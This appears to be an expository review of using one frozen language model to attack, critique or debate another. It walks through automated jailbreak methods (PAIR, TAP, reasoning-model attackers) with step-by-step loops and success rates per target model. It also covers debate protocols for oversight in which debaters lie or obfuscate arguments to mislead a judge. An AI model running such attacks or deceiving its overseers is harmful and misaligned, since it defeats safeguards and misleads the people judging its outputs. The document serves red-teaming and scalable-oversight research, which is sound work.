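# Using One Language Model to Critique or Attack Another at Inference Time

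## Two fixed models set against each other: the set-ups and the measures

A large language model is a program that continues text. It contains billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer adjusts during training until the model produces the continuations the developer wants. People then run the finished model, a stage called inference. A model is frozen if its weights stay the same during this stage, whatever users type. Most language models that carry out tasks for people are frozen, which *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes to the cost and complexity of continual retraining.

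A prompt (the instructions and other text that a model reads before it replies) can tell one frozen model to attack, criticise or argue against another. A short program carries messages between them. The two may be copies of the same model with different instructions. Researchers use such pairings to find a model's failures before its users run into them, and to get better answers than one model gives alone. How good the results look depends heavily on what they are compared with.

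### What a prompt can change

A prompt can greatly change a frozen model's behaviour. A model given a few worked examples of an unfamiliar task can often do the next one, which researchers call in-context learning. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes this as a way to activate knowledge the model picked up in training. On that view, telling a model to be hostile may help it find faults it would otherwise miss, but telling it to act as an expert won't enable it to do mathematics it can't already do.

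Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, made the relation between prompting and training exact for a single block of the network. In such a block an attention layer, which gathers information from the surrounding text, hands a vector to a layer with weight matrix $W$. Write $a$ for that vector when some stretch of context is missing and $a'$ for the vector when it is present. With the context, the network computes $Wa'$. It would compute exactly the same thing without the context if someone changed the weights from $W$ to $W+\Delta W$, where

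$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a'-a)\,a^{T}}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}}$$

(Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $a$ gives $W(a'-a)$, the missing part.) So a prompt has the same effect as a small, very specific piece of retraining, although nobody carries out that retraining. The computer never stores $\Delta W$, the formula gives a different one for each token (a word or part of a word), and the effect disappears when the context is removed.

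A frozen model therefore retains a contest only in its context window, the text it can take in at once. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes the window as the fastest channel for new information but the most volatile, since the model loses whatever no longer fits. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, compare this condition to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but forms no new ones. They take the analogy from *Nested Learning* (2025).

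One reason to pair two models, rather than ask one model once, is to save on human labour. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, observed that human testers are expensive, which limits the number and variety of test questions they write, whereas a model can write hundreds of thousands. Another reason is the hope that finding a fault in an answer is easier than writing a faultless one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, went further and proposed that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, so a judge could reach the truth about questions the judge could never settle alone. They noted that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

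### Attack

Red teaming is the deliberate search for a model's failures. Much of it looks for jailbreaks, which are inputs a user writes to get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker may instead be a third party who plants an instruction in a web page or email, which the assistant follows when it reads the text for the user. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) lists both among the attacks a model remains vulnerable to when its safety training used a fixed set of examples.

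An automated attack runs like this:

1. The attacker receives a goal, such as a type of forbidden content, and writes a message meant to get the target to produce it.
2. The target replies.
3. A judge reads the message and the reply and decides whether the target failed.
4. If it did not, the attacker reads the reply and the verdict and tries again, until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.

The simplest form of the method of Perez and colleagues stops after step 3, once it has generated many questions, collected the replies and picked out the bad ones. Methods such as PAIR, introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), added the retry. In PAIR, the attacker sees the whole history of its attempts while the target sees only the current message, so only the attacker adapts.

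The judge decides whether an attack succeeded. Chao and colleagues treat it as a function that takes a message and a reply and returns 1 or 0. The judge can be a person, a program that looks for certain phrases, or a third language model. For a prompt injection, a program can sometimes determine success by checking whether the assistant performed the planted action. For harmful text, there is usually no reference answer to check against, so the judge's mistakes directly affect the score.

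The name "attack success rate" is misleading. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rate normally gives the share of *goals* an attacker reached, not the share of attacks that worked. Some studies make one attempt per goal, while others make fifty or several hundred and count the goal as reached if any attempt succeeds. Both kinds of study report the resulting percentage as the attack success rate.

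### Critique

The second set-up aims at a better answer:

1. The generator writes an answer.
2. The critic, which may be the same model with a different prompt, reads the answer and points out faults.
3. The generator writes a revised answer in the light of the criticism.
4. The exchange repeats for a fixed number of rounds, or until the critic has no more objections.

One can score the critic on whether the faults it reports are real, or score the whole loop on whether the last answer is better than the first. These scores can differ. A critic may correctly spot an error that the generator cannot fix, and a confident but mistaken critic may lead the generator to abandon a correct answer. An accurate evaluation therefore has to count both the answers that change from wrong to right and those that change from right to wrong. An answer key is enough to check a mathematics problem, and a set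 of tests is enough for a program, but a person or, often, another model has to read both versions of an essay or proof.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) adopts an earlier survey's distinction between whether a model can improve its own answer and whether a process that includes a second model ends with a better answer. It also matters whether the critic can bring in new information, by running the code or looking up a source, because a critic that has only the text the generator already had can add only judgement.

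### Debate

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) distinguishes two procedures called "debate" by their purpose. In one, models exchange answers to improve their joint output. In the other, they argue to help a judge who may be unable to work out or check the answer alone.

Group debate serves the first purpose. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, ran it in this form:

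1. Several models, usually copies of one, answer a question independently.
2. Each model reads the others' answers and writes an updated one.
3. Step 2 repeats for a set number of rounds, and the answer on which the models converge is the result.

No model acts as judge. In some versions a central model pools the answers each round, and if the models still differ at the end, the most common answer can be used. The method succeeds if the final answer matches the answer key. "Debate" is a slightly loose term here, because under the instruction in step 2 each model only has to take the other answers into account and doesn't have to disagree with them.

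In judged debate the opposition is built in:

1. Two models receive a question, and each argues for a different answer.
2. They take turns making statements, and each can attack what the other has said.
3. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks an answer.

Studies report the judge's accuracy because a persuasive debater can win while arguing for the wrong answer. The procedure succeeds when the judge picks the right answer, which the experimenter knows and the judge doesn't.

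To find out what the opponent contributes, researchers remove it and keep everything else, a set-up called consultancy. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) have one model argue for one answer while the judge asks it questions and no one contradicts it. They give the consultant the wrong answer to defend in half of the cases, which they acknowledge makes consultancy rather easy to beat. They also added a simpler comparison, in which the judge answers without any help, and ran "open" versions, in which the consultant or one of the debaters chooses its own side.

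Judges in such experiments can be at a disadvantage because the debaters have read an article that the judges cannot see, or because the debaters are more capable. Researchers call the second a capability gap and usually estimate it from benchmark scores. A quotation can supply information the judge lacks, but it is much less clear that it can make up for a difference in ability.

### Prompting an adversary and training one

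Contests between models are older than chatbots. *Generative Adversarial Nets*, by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, introduced a method in which one network produces samples and a second estimates whether a sample came from the real data or from the first network. Training adjusts both at once, the first to cause errors in the second and the second to make fewer errors, so each faces an opponent that keeps improving.

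In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train a single model that plays attacker and defender in turn, updating its weights from the outcomes. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* trains two separate models jointly. Liu and colleagues state that their theoretical safety guarantee does not hold if either side is fixed.

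Some attackers fall between these designs and a bare prompt, and Perez and colleagues tried several on the same target. Their simplest attacker had only an instruction. Another also had a handful of its own earlier questions in the prompt, with those that had provoked bad replies more likely to appear. Neither method changes the weights. For two further attackers, they did change the weights, by training on the successful questions and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards the attacker for each harmful reply. The attacker with earlier questions in its prompt shows how close prompting can come to learning, but it loses the benefit of those questions when they are deleted.

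A prompt-only pairing retains nothing once the context ends. An attacker that needed forty attempts to find a weakness starts the next session with no record of it. The target also remains just as vulnerable until a developer retrains it or puts a filter in front of it. Saving text partly solves the problem. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) had a frozen model write a short rule after each task and search those rules during later ones (they work for the company that makes the memory system they tested). The rules are stored in a file, but they still reach the model only through its prompt.

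Despite the loss, a prompted adversary has the advantage of needing no access to any model's weights. It only needs to send messages and read replies, so an outsider can run it against the same model that the public uses.

The distinction matters more for debate, because Irving and colleagues proposed it as a training method. Models would debate each other repeatedly before a human judge, and after training, a user could take a model's opening answer without running the debate. Two fixed models prompted to argue have had no such training. Kenton and colleagues state that the theory covers only debaters that have converged in training, and that their own experiments with fixed models are a stand-in for that case.

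### What a fair test compares

Pairing two models takes more computation than asking one model once, sometimes many times more. The obvious baseline, one model asked once, shows whether the extra computation improved the results, but not whether the opposition between the models caused the improvement. Pavlíček and colleagues note that the same computation could instead be used to run a larger model or to ask the same model several times.

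Asking several times takes a different form for attacks than for answers. An attack has to work only once, so the comparison is best-of-N: make N independent attempts and count a success if any gets through. If one attempt at a goal succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of N succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If $p$ is 1%, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is about 63%. To show that its strategy helps, an attacker with a hundred tries has to succeed on such a goal more than 63% of the time, not just more than 1%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want every new attack that counts success this way to be compared with repeatedly sending the unmodified request to a target whose replies vary.

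For ordinary questions, nobody knows which of the N answers is right, so the usual method is majority voting, which picks the most common one. *Debate or Vote* (2025) defines it as pooling the models' initial responses without any debate, which makes it a natural control for group debate. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) also matches the number of answers. Three models debating for three rounds produce nine answers, so the control is a vote among nine independent ones. Nine calls in a debate still use more compute than nine independent calls, because each later call has to process a longer transcript. Among the studies that Pavlíček and colleagues review, some equalise the number of responses, one caps reasoning tokens, and one uses running time.

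Comparing the fixed attacker with a trained one shows how much the attacker loses by having frozen weights. Comparing it with human testers shows whether it finds what people find, though this depends on the testers' skill and how much time they had. For their human comparison, Perez and colleagues used questions that paid adversaries had written for an earlier dataset. When the paired models differ in ability, the stronger one should also answer alone, because a strong critic may look useful merely by passing its own better answer to a weak generator.

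### Kinds of evidence

A mathematical proof can show what ideal players would achieve under stated assumptions, but not that a prompted model plays anything like them. Testing that takes controlled experiments that keep the model, the questions and the budget the same and vary only whether there is an opponent. These experiments can establish that the opponent made the difference, but only for the models and tasks tested, and models change quickly. Audits compare a judge's verdicts with those of careful human readers, which shows how far to trust the success rates that other studies report.

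Cases from practice, such as checking competition proofs or examining a new model before release, often have no control group, but they can still prove that a pairing found a real fault. Within red teaming, Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish work that serves as an existence proof, for which one confirmed failure is enough, from work that measures a rate. An attack that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Perez and colleagues describe an empty result as evidence of low risk on the kind of test cases that the attacker happened to generate.

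## What theory predicts

The case for debate is that a liar has to defend every part of a false story, while an opponent can win by refuting one part. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full comparison of the two places, but if both debaters always make the best argument available, the exchange is evidence about all the arguments they left out. Similarly, a beginner can watch two Go professionals play one game, count the score and guess which is stronger.

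Complexity theory makes the idea precise. Replace the judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, $H$ can settle only the questions it can work out itself, the class P. If a model supplies a solution $x$ for $H$ to check, the reach extends to NP, the questions whose solutions are quick to verify. Adding an opponent who tries to refute $x$ extends it again. Alice now wins on question $q$ if

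$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

that is, if she has some $x$ that survives every possible reply $y$. Each further round adds another quantifier. When the number of rounds may grow polynomially too, perfect play lets the same limited judge decide everything in PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory however long the computation takes.

Counting primes shows how this works. Alice states how many primes there are below a trillion and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. She then splits that half the same way. After about forty splits they disagree about a single number, so the judge only has to do some addition and test whether that number is prime.

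Irving and colleagues also tested a toy version of debate. Two players saw a handwritten digit and argued for different labels by revealing one pixel at a time to a judge, an image classifier trained to guess digits from a few random pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when an honest player and a lying player chose the six pixels. OpenAI, where they worked, explained that an image is more likely to contain pixels that make a convincing case for the truth than for a lie. The liar had to commit to a false label in advance, and accuracy was only 74.4% without that rule. Unlike two language models in conversation, these players were search programs that simulated 10,000 continuations before every move, with full access to the judge, so they came close to perfect play.

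### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half of the range contains the lie, and he always does because the theorem allows him unlimited computing power. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem.

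Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number from cryptography. A quick test shows that it has prime factors smaller than itself, but finding them is far harder. The dishonest debater picks some number $X$ and claims that there is no factor below $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one is false could also factor the number. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, saying that it contains an error that is hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would fool a real judge, because the two arguments look so different, but they thought the obfuscated arguments in their physics debates were indistinguishable from honest ones.

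Spot checks help little, because if one step in a thousand is wrong, checking fifty at random finds it only 5% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only arguments that are short enough to search for a flaw or robust enough that a few flaws would not matter. They also noted that experts can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check.

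### Repairs to the protocol

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by dropping the repeated splitting. Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob points to one step he disputes, and a human judges only that step. The honest side needs only polynomial work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is.

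People disagree about judgement calls, so a second version uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and leaves one out because she estimates a 75% chance that a human rater would find a serious flaw in it. If Bob objects, several raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a serious flaw is close enough to 75%. This version requires a final conclusion that doesn't change much when people's answers to the individual questions shift slightly. The number of human judgements needed grows with the square of the conclusion's sensitivity to those shifts.

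Writing everything out is a demanding requirement. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* observes that a version of an argument that a person could check may be too long for a model to produce, even when the version a model could check is short. The debaters could then explore only part of the long version, which brings the obfuscation problem back.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed Bob's task. Alice still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob only gives each one a probability of being true. Alice must then pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Suppose she has hidden one false subclaim among ten and neither of them knows where it is. Bob rates each at 90%. Whichever Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only a tenth, and if she does the same one level down,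 he is off by a hundredth. Her reward is proportional to his error, so she gains very little from obfuscation.

The drawback is that Bob can defeat a correct argument by casting a little doubt on many subclaims. An honest Alice is sure to win only with a stable argument. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$, for some modest number $\rho$. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of the favourable ones must be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho=4$. For a chain of twenty steps that must all hold, $\rho=20$. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an expected reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of levels of splitting. With three levels, the guaranteed minimum is 1/256 for the drug studies and 1/160,000 for the chain. If Alice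 can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true.

These results are still changing. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. The 2025 version suggested making arguments stable by taking a majority over independent pieces of evidence for each subclaim. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* stresses that the protocol cannot verify that the evidence is independent. The post's analysis had not been checked by a specialist, but the original paper lists the same gap as an open problem.

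Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) returned to debaters with unlimited computing power in *Debate is efficient with your time* and asked how much of a debate the judge has to read. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation, and the other, Bob, names a step that is wrong. For $s$ steps, the judge needs to read at most $\log_2 s+3$ bits: $\log_2 s$ to identify the step, one for its output and two for its inputs. For a million steps, that is about 23 bits.

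Even when a debate reaches the correct verdict, a debater may influence the judge's beliefs about something else. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out that many different truthful arguments can win, so a debater can choose among them for this purpose. In the 2023 protocol, they found that a debater could bias its probabilities slightly without hurting its chance of winning, and that the information this leaked about an unrelated question could grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

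### What two prompted models lack

These theorems all show that the honest side has a good strategy, but prompting a model does not make it play that strategy. In prover-estimator debate, the proof constructs Bob by playing repeatedly against a fixed Alice and adjusting his probabilities until she can no longer tell them from the truth. A prompted Bob states probabilities without going through this process. Irving and colleagues called optimal play unachievable for any practical system. They hoped that nearly optimal play would still be mostly honest, but described that hope as "far from a solid argument".

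The lack of training matters most when a debater stays silent. In the 2023 protocol, the models debate without any human after training, and the user accepts Alice's answer unless Bob objects. Accepting it by default is reasonable if training has rewarded Bob for catching errors, but a frozen model may raise no objection because it missed an error.

Two copies of one model meet the requirement that the players be about equally strong. Irving and colleagues warn that otherwise the stronger player may tell lies that the weaker cannot refute. But copies also share the same gaps in knowledge, so neither can raise a fact that both lack. The judge is another weak point, because the theorems use an algorithm that never misjudges the final step, whereas people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. The theory therefore gives reasons why debate between prompted models might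 work, but no estimate of how often it will.

### When critique pays

Critique relies on a simpler assumption, that checking is easier than generating, and needs no judge or equilibrium. The assumption is clearly true of some tasks. Multiplying two numbers is easier than factoring their product, and running a program's tests is easier than writing the program. It is much less clear for an essay, or for a proof with one bad step, because the critic has to read all of it and then produce its own judgement.

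Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, specify that passing a check should count as evidence only if the check has a known chance of exposing a fault when there is one, whatever the other side replies. For example, if a conference schedule has to meet twenty requirements, checking one at random has at least a 1 in 20 chance of catching a schedule that breaks any of them. When a prompted critic reads the schedule and approves it, the chance that it would have caught a fault is unknown, even if the critic is accurate on average, because the generator's mistakes may be the ones the critic tends to miss.

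More checking also raises the chance of rejecting correct work. A reviewer who wrongly fails a sound item 1% of the time and checks all twenty requirements will reject a perfect schedule about 18% of the time, if those mistakes are independent.

The same trade-off decides whether critique improves answers. Let $p$ be the generator's accuracy. The critic objects to a share $t$ of the wrong answers (its hit rate) and a share $f$ of the right ones (its false alarm rate). When it objects to a wrong answer, the generator's revision is right with probability $r$, the repair rate. When it objects to a right answer, the revision is wrong with probability $b$, the breakage rate. If the generator revises only after an objection, the share of answers that go from wrong to right is $(1-p)tr$, the share that go the other way is $pfb$, and accuracy changes by

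$$(1-p)\,t\,r \;-\; p\,f\,b$$

Consider a critic that looks quite good: it catches half of all errors ($t=0.5$) and objects to only a tenth of correct answers ($f=0.1$). Let $r=0.4$ and $b=0.3$. For a thousand answers the count is:

| | Generator at 80% | Generator at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers at the start | 200 | 50 |
| Wrong answers the critic objects to | 100 | 25 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 40 | 10 |
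| Right answers at the start | 800 | 950 |
| Right answers the critic objects to | 80 | 95 |
| Right answers broken | 24 | 28.5 |
| Change in accuracy | +1.6 points | about −1.9 points |

The critic is equally good in both columns. The better generator just has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to spoil. Critique breaks even at

$$p^{*}=\frac{tr}{tr+fb}$$

which is about 87% here. The true break-even point is probably lower, because the errors that a better generator still makes are likely to be harder to spot and to repair, so $t$ and $r$ should fall as $p$ rises.

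Asking the critic again doesn't necessarily help. Suppose it checks each answer three times independently and the generator revises after any objection. The hit rate rises from 50% to 87.5%, but the false alarm rate rises from 10% to 27%, and the gain for the 80% generator shrinks from 1.6 points to 0.5. On this account, a critic that never raises a false alarm cannot do harm, which is one reason to expect more from critics that can run tests.

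### Why group debate may change nothing on average

In group debate, each model reads several answers and revises its own. *Debate or Vote* proves that, under certain assumptions, these rounds of revision leave each model's expected correctness unchanged. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. It may rise or fall, but its expected next value always equals its present one.

The proof starts from a simplified model of a debater. Each possible answer has a positive weight, and the debater gives an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. (Formally, the debater draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution and then draws an answer from those, which gives each answer the same probability on average.) If the correct answer has weight $\alpha$ out of a total $S$, the debater is right with probability $p=\alpha/S$.

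1. In each round the debater reads $n$ answers, including its own, and adds 1 to the weight of an answer each time it sees it.
2. If $c$ of the $n$ answers are correct, its new probability of being right is $(\alpha+c)/(S+n)$.
3. If the debaters it reads are right with probability $p$ on average, the expected value of $c$ is $np$.
4. Since $\alpha=pS$, the expected new probability is

$$\frac{pS+np}{S+n}=p$$

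For example, suppose five identical debaters choose between two answers, with weight 3 on the right one and 2 on the wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. If all five answer correctly, the chance that each debater's next answer is right rises to 80%. If only one does, it falls to 40%. The average over all possible outcomes, weighted by how often each occurs, is still 60%.

Voting works differently because independent errors partly cancel. A majority of these five debaters is right 68.3% of the time before any debate, but only 66.7% after one round. The second figure follows from the same model, though not from the theorem, which covers the individual debater rather than the vote. The majority's accuracy falls because debate makes the debaters' errors more correlated, so they cancel less in a vote.

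The most important assumption is in step 1, where the debaters count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so a valid proof counts the same as a confident mistake. Proponents of debate believe that good reasons persuade more often than bad ones. If they do, correct answers get extra weight and accuracy tends to rise, but if fluent errors persuade more often, it tends to fall. The theorem therefore shows what happens when arguments carry no information, but it doesn't establish whether real models behave that way.

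Step 3 holds for identical models that all read one another, but it too can fail when each model sees only its neighbours in a line or ring, or when a strong model debates weak ones. In the second case, the weak models can improve in expectation while the strong one gets worse. The pooled belief of unequal models can still be a martingale if every model reads all the others and all start with the same total weight. The result would also fail if the models received new evidence that favours the truth, such as the output of a program, and it does not cover judged debate.

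*Debate or Vote* describes the average accuracy of real models over five rounds as essentially flat, which is true of several benchmarks but not all. Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic, and copies of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 63% to 70% on arithmetic in a single round. The theorem's exact balance looks like a useful baseline, but real models depart from it in both directions.

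The researchers also deliberately biased the debate toward correct answers, using the answer key to freeze any model's answer as soon as it was correct while leaving wrong answers open to revision. Accuracy on formal logic after five rounds of debate and a vote rose from 50% to 68%. Nobody could do this in practice, since it requires already knowing the answer.

### Why attack is different

An attacker nearly has that answer key, because the target's reply shows whether each attempt produced the forbidden text or got the assistant to carry out the planted instruction. The attacker can keep a success and discard everything else. A debater that finds the right answer in the first round gets no such confirmation and may be talked out of it in the second.

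An attack has no breakage rate for the same reason. A failed attempt uses up a query, but it cannot undo an earlier success. A confirmed failure by the target also counts even if neither side played well.

The advantage depends on judging replies correctly. If a judge even occasionally counts a harmless reply as a success, those errors accumulate over repeated attempts just as real successes do, and a target that never fails will eventually appear to have failed.

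## Experiments with a prompted attacker

In 2022, Perez and colleagues tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights. The attacker was also Gopher, but with a different prompt. That prompt was only the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and contained no instruction to be hostile. The team sampled half a million questions this way and put each one to the chatbot. A smaller model they had trained to recognise offensive text flagged 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7%.

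The chatbot's failure rate seems low, but nobody had to write the questions, and the failures were varied enough to sort into types. For example, the chatbot insulted users and repeated discriminatory jokes from its training data. A new prompt, which usually took a few minutes of trial and error to write, could make the attacker test for a different problem. In one such test, the chatbot gave out real phone numbers, including those of hospitals, as its own.

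Their stronger attackers show that a higher rate of offensive replies can come with less varied questions. One attacker was prompted with five of its own earlier questions at a time, chosen with a heavy bias toward those that had drawn offensive replies. A question whose reply scored 0.9 for offensiveness was about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one whose reply scored 0.1. This attacker drew offensive replies more often than the bare prompt did, and its questions were about as varied. Reinforcement learning pushed the rate above 40%, but 78% of the resulting questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker kept asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

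That is over 400 failures per thousand questions, compared with 37, but a developer could probably eliminate most of the 400 by fixing the chatbot's answer to one question. The higher rate may still be preferable to someone who wants to know how a determined attacker would fare, while someone looking for unknown problems needs the variety.

A slightly stronger penalty for drifting away from the original model kept the trained attacker from becoming repetitive, and it matched paid human adversaries on both difficulty and variety. However, 36% of the humans' questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the bare prompt. Perez and colleagues took this as a sign that people and models find different failures. All these counts depend on the classifier, and the researchers advise using an inaccurate one only to find candidates for a second check.

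### PAIR: thirty short conversations

Unlike the bare-prompt attacker, PAIR's attacker receives each reply before writing its next message. For each goal, Chao and colleagues start thirty copies of the attacker, the open model Mixtral 8x7B, in separate conversations called streams. Its instructions include a few examples. Each copy writes up to three messages, with a short note on how each improves on the one before. The search ends at the first success in any stream.

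A goal can therefore take up to 90 queries. Chao and colleagues used 100 goals from JailbreakBench, a public test set, with these results:

| Target | Goals reached | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 10.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 |
| Llama-2 | 4% | 56.0 |
| Claude-1 | 3% | 13.7 |
| Claude-2 | 0% | none |

The last column averages only over the goals that PAIR reached, so it can mislead. Claude-1's average covers only three goals, yet it makes Claude-1 look easier to break than GPT-4.

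A successful PAIR attack on Vicuna took about half a minute and cost about three cents. An older method, which needs the target's weights to search for strings of tokens, used 256,000 queries per goal and succeeded on only 56% of goals with Vicuna and 2% with Llama-2. PAIR's messages were ordinary prose, which made some of them reusable against other models. Of those that worked on GPT-4, 71% also worked on Vicuna, but none worked on Claude-2.

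The attacker, judge and budget were the same in every row of the table, yet the rate runs from 88% to zero, so it describes a pairing rather than an attack. Changing the attacker moves it too. Against Vicuna, Mixtral reached 88% of the goals, Vicuna itself 78%, and GPT-3.5, the largest of the three, only 69%. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's own safety training got in the way, and that open models keep more easily to the required format. The instructions also matter. Removing the examples from Mixtral's prompt cut its rate from 93% to 76%. (The unaltered prompt scored 93% in that test and 88% in the main one, so differences of a few points mean little.)

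Claude-2's zero reflects 9,000 failed queries, which is decent evidence that this attacker could not break it with these instructions, but weak evidence about any other attacker. Chao and colleagues note that breaking such models may require prompts adjusted by hand.

To choose a judge, they had three experts label 100 exchanges, about half of them jailbreaks, and compared six automatic judges with the experts' majority view. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 88% of the time. A rule-based judge wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless exchanges, and a small trained classifier missed 74% of the jailbreaks. They chose Llama Guard, an open model made for filtering, because it wrongly flagged only 7% of the harmless exchanges and anyone can rerun it, although it missed 47% of the jailbreaks.

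Because of those misses, PAIR's rates are probably too low, though not by half, since the attacker keeps trying after a missed success and may succeed again. Llama Guard's false alarms must come mainly from borderline replies rather than flat refusals, so they would inflate the rates of targets that partly comply. If 7% of harmless replies triggered a false alarm at random, almost every goal would show a false success within 90 tries, but none of Claude-2's 9,000 replies got a 1.

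Chao and colleagues chose a wide and shallow search, thirty streams of three messages each, because successes were most likely on a stream's first or second message, and in streams longer than fifty messages the attacker got stuck repeating itself. Successes would bunch up early even if the attacker learned nothing from feedback, because it would achieve the easy goals first. Suppose any message succeeds with probability 50% on half of the goals and 1% on the other half, and every message is an independent try. Then the attacker achieves 25.5% of the goals with the first message, another 13.0% with the second and another 6.7% with the third. Early successes are therefore what we would expect from an attacker that refines nothing, but they don't rule out one that refines a little. A direct test would compare thirty streams of three messages with ninety streams of one.

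### Keeping the best attempts

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAP, which turns PAIR's separate streams into a tree. In each round, the attacker writes four variants of every message it has kept. An evaluator model removes off-topic variants before they reach the target, then scores the target's replies from 1 to 10. The ten highest-scoring messages are kept for the next round. The search ends when a reply scores 10 or after ten rounds.

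With GPT-4 as the target, TAP succeeded on 90% of 50 goals, compared with 60% for PAIR, and used fewer queries (29 on average, against 40). With Claude 3 Opus, TAP succeeded on 60% of the goals and PAIR on 24%, but TAP used twice as many queries. Both methods mostly failed against Llama-2, where TAP succeeded on 4% of the goals and PAIR on none.

They then removed one part at a time, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target:

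| Version | Goals reached | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Keeps off-topic messages | 72% | 55.4 |
| Writes one variant instead of four | 48% | 33.1 |

The last row bears on the question that PAIR left open. The version tested there revises a single message each round, and to make up for its narrower search, Mehrotra and colleagues ran it forty times and counted a goal as reached if any run succeeded. It still did much worse than choosing among variants. So feedback does seem to help when it is a score used to pick out near misses.

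One weakness is that GPT-4 both steered the search and counted the successes, so the search favours messages whose replies GPT-4 rates too highly. Mehrotra and colleagues also labelled replies by hand, without knowing which method had produced them, and found the same overall pattern.

### Reasoning models and a pooled 97%

PAIR and TAP show the target one message at a time. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) let the target see the whole conversation, so an attacker could build up to its request. Their attackers were four reasoning models, which write out private reasoning before each reply: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. A system prompt (standing instructions given to a model before a conversation) gave the attacker one of 70 harmful goals. Each attacker pursued every goal in a ten-turn conversation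 with each of nine targets, for a total of 2,520 conversations and 25,200 replies. Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant instructions detailed enough for a layperson to follow.

The headline result is a success rate of 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 goals. It counts a goal as reached if any of the four attackers got a 5 out of any of the nine targets. Other ways of pooling the same conversations give very different figures:

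| Conversations pooled | Goals reached | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attackers, all targets | 68 of 70 | 97.14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (strongest attacker), all targets | 63 of 70 | 90% |
| Qwen3 235B (weakest attacker), all targets | 9 of 70 | 12.86% |
| All attackers, DeepSeek-V3 (least resistant target) | 63 of 70 | 90% |
| All attackers, GPT-4o | 43 of 70 | 61.43% |
| All attackers, Claude 4 Sonnet (most resistant target) | 2 of 70 | 2.86% |

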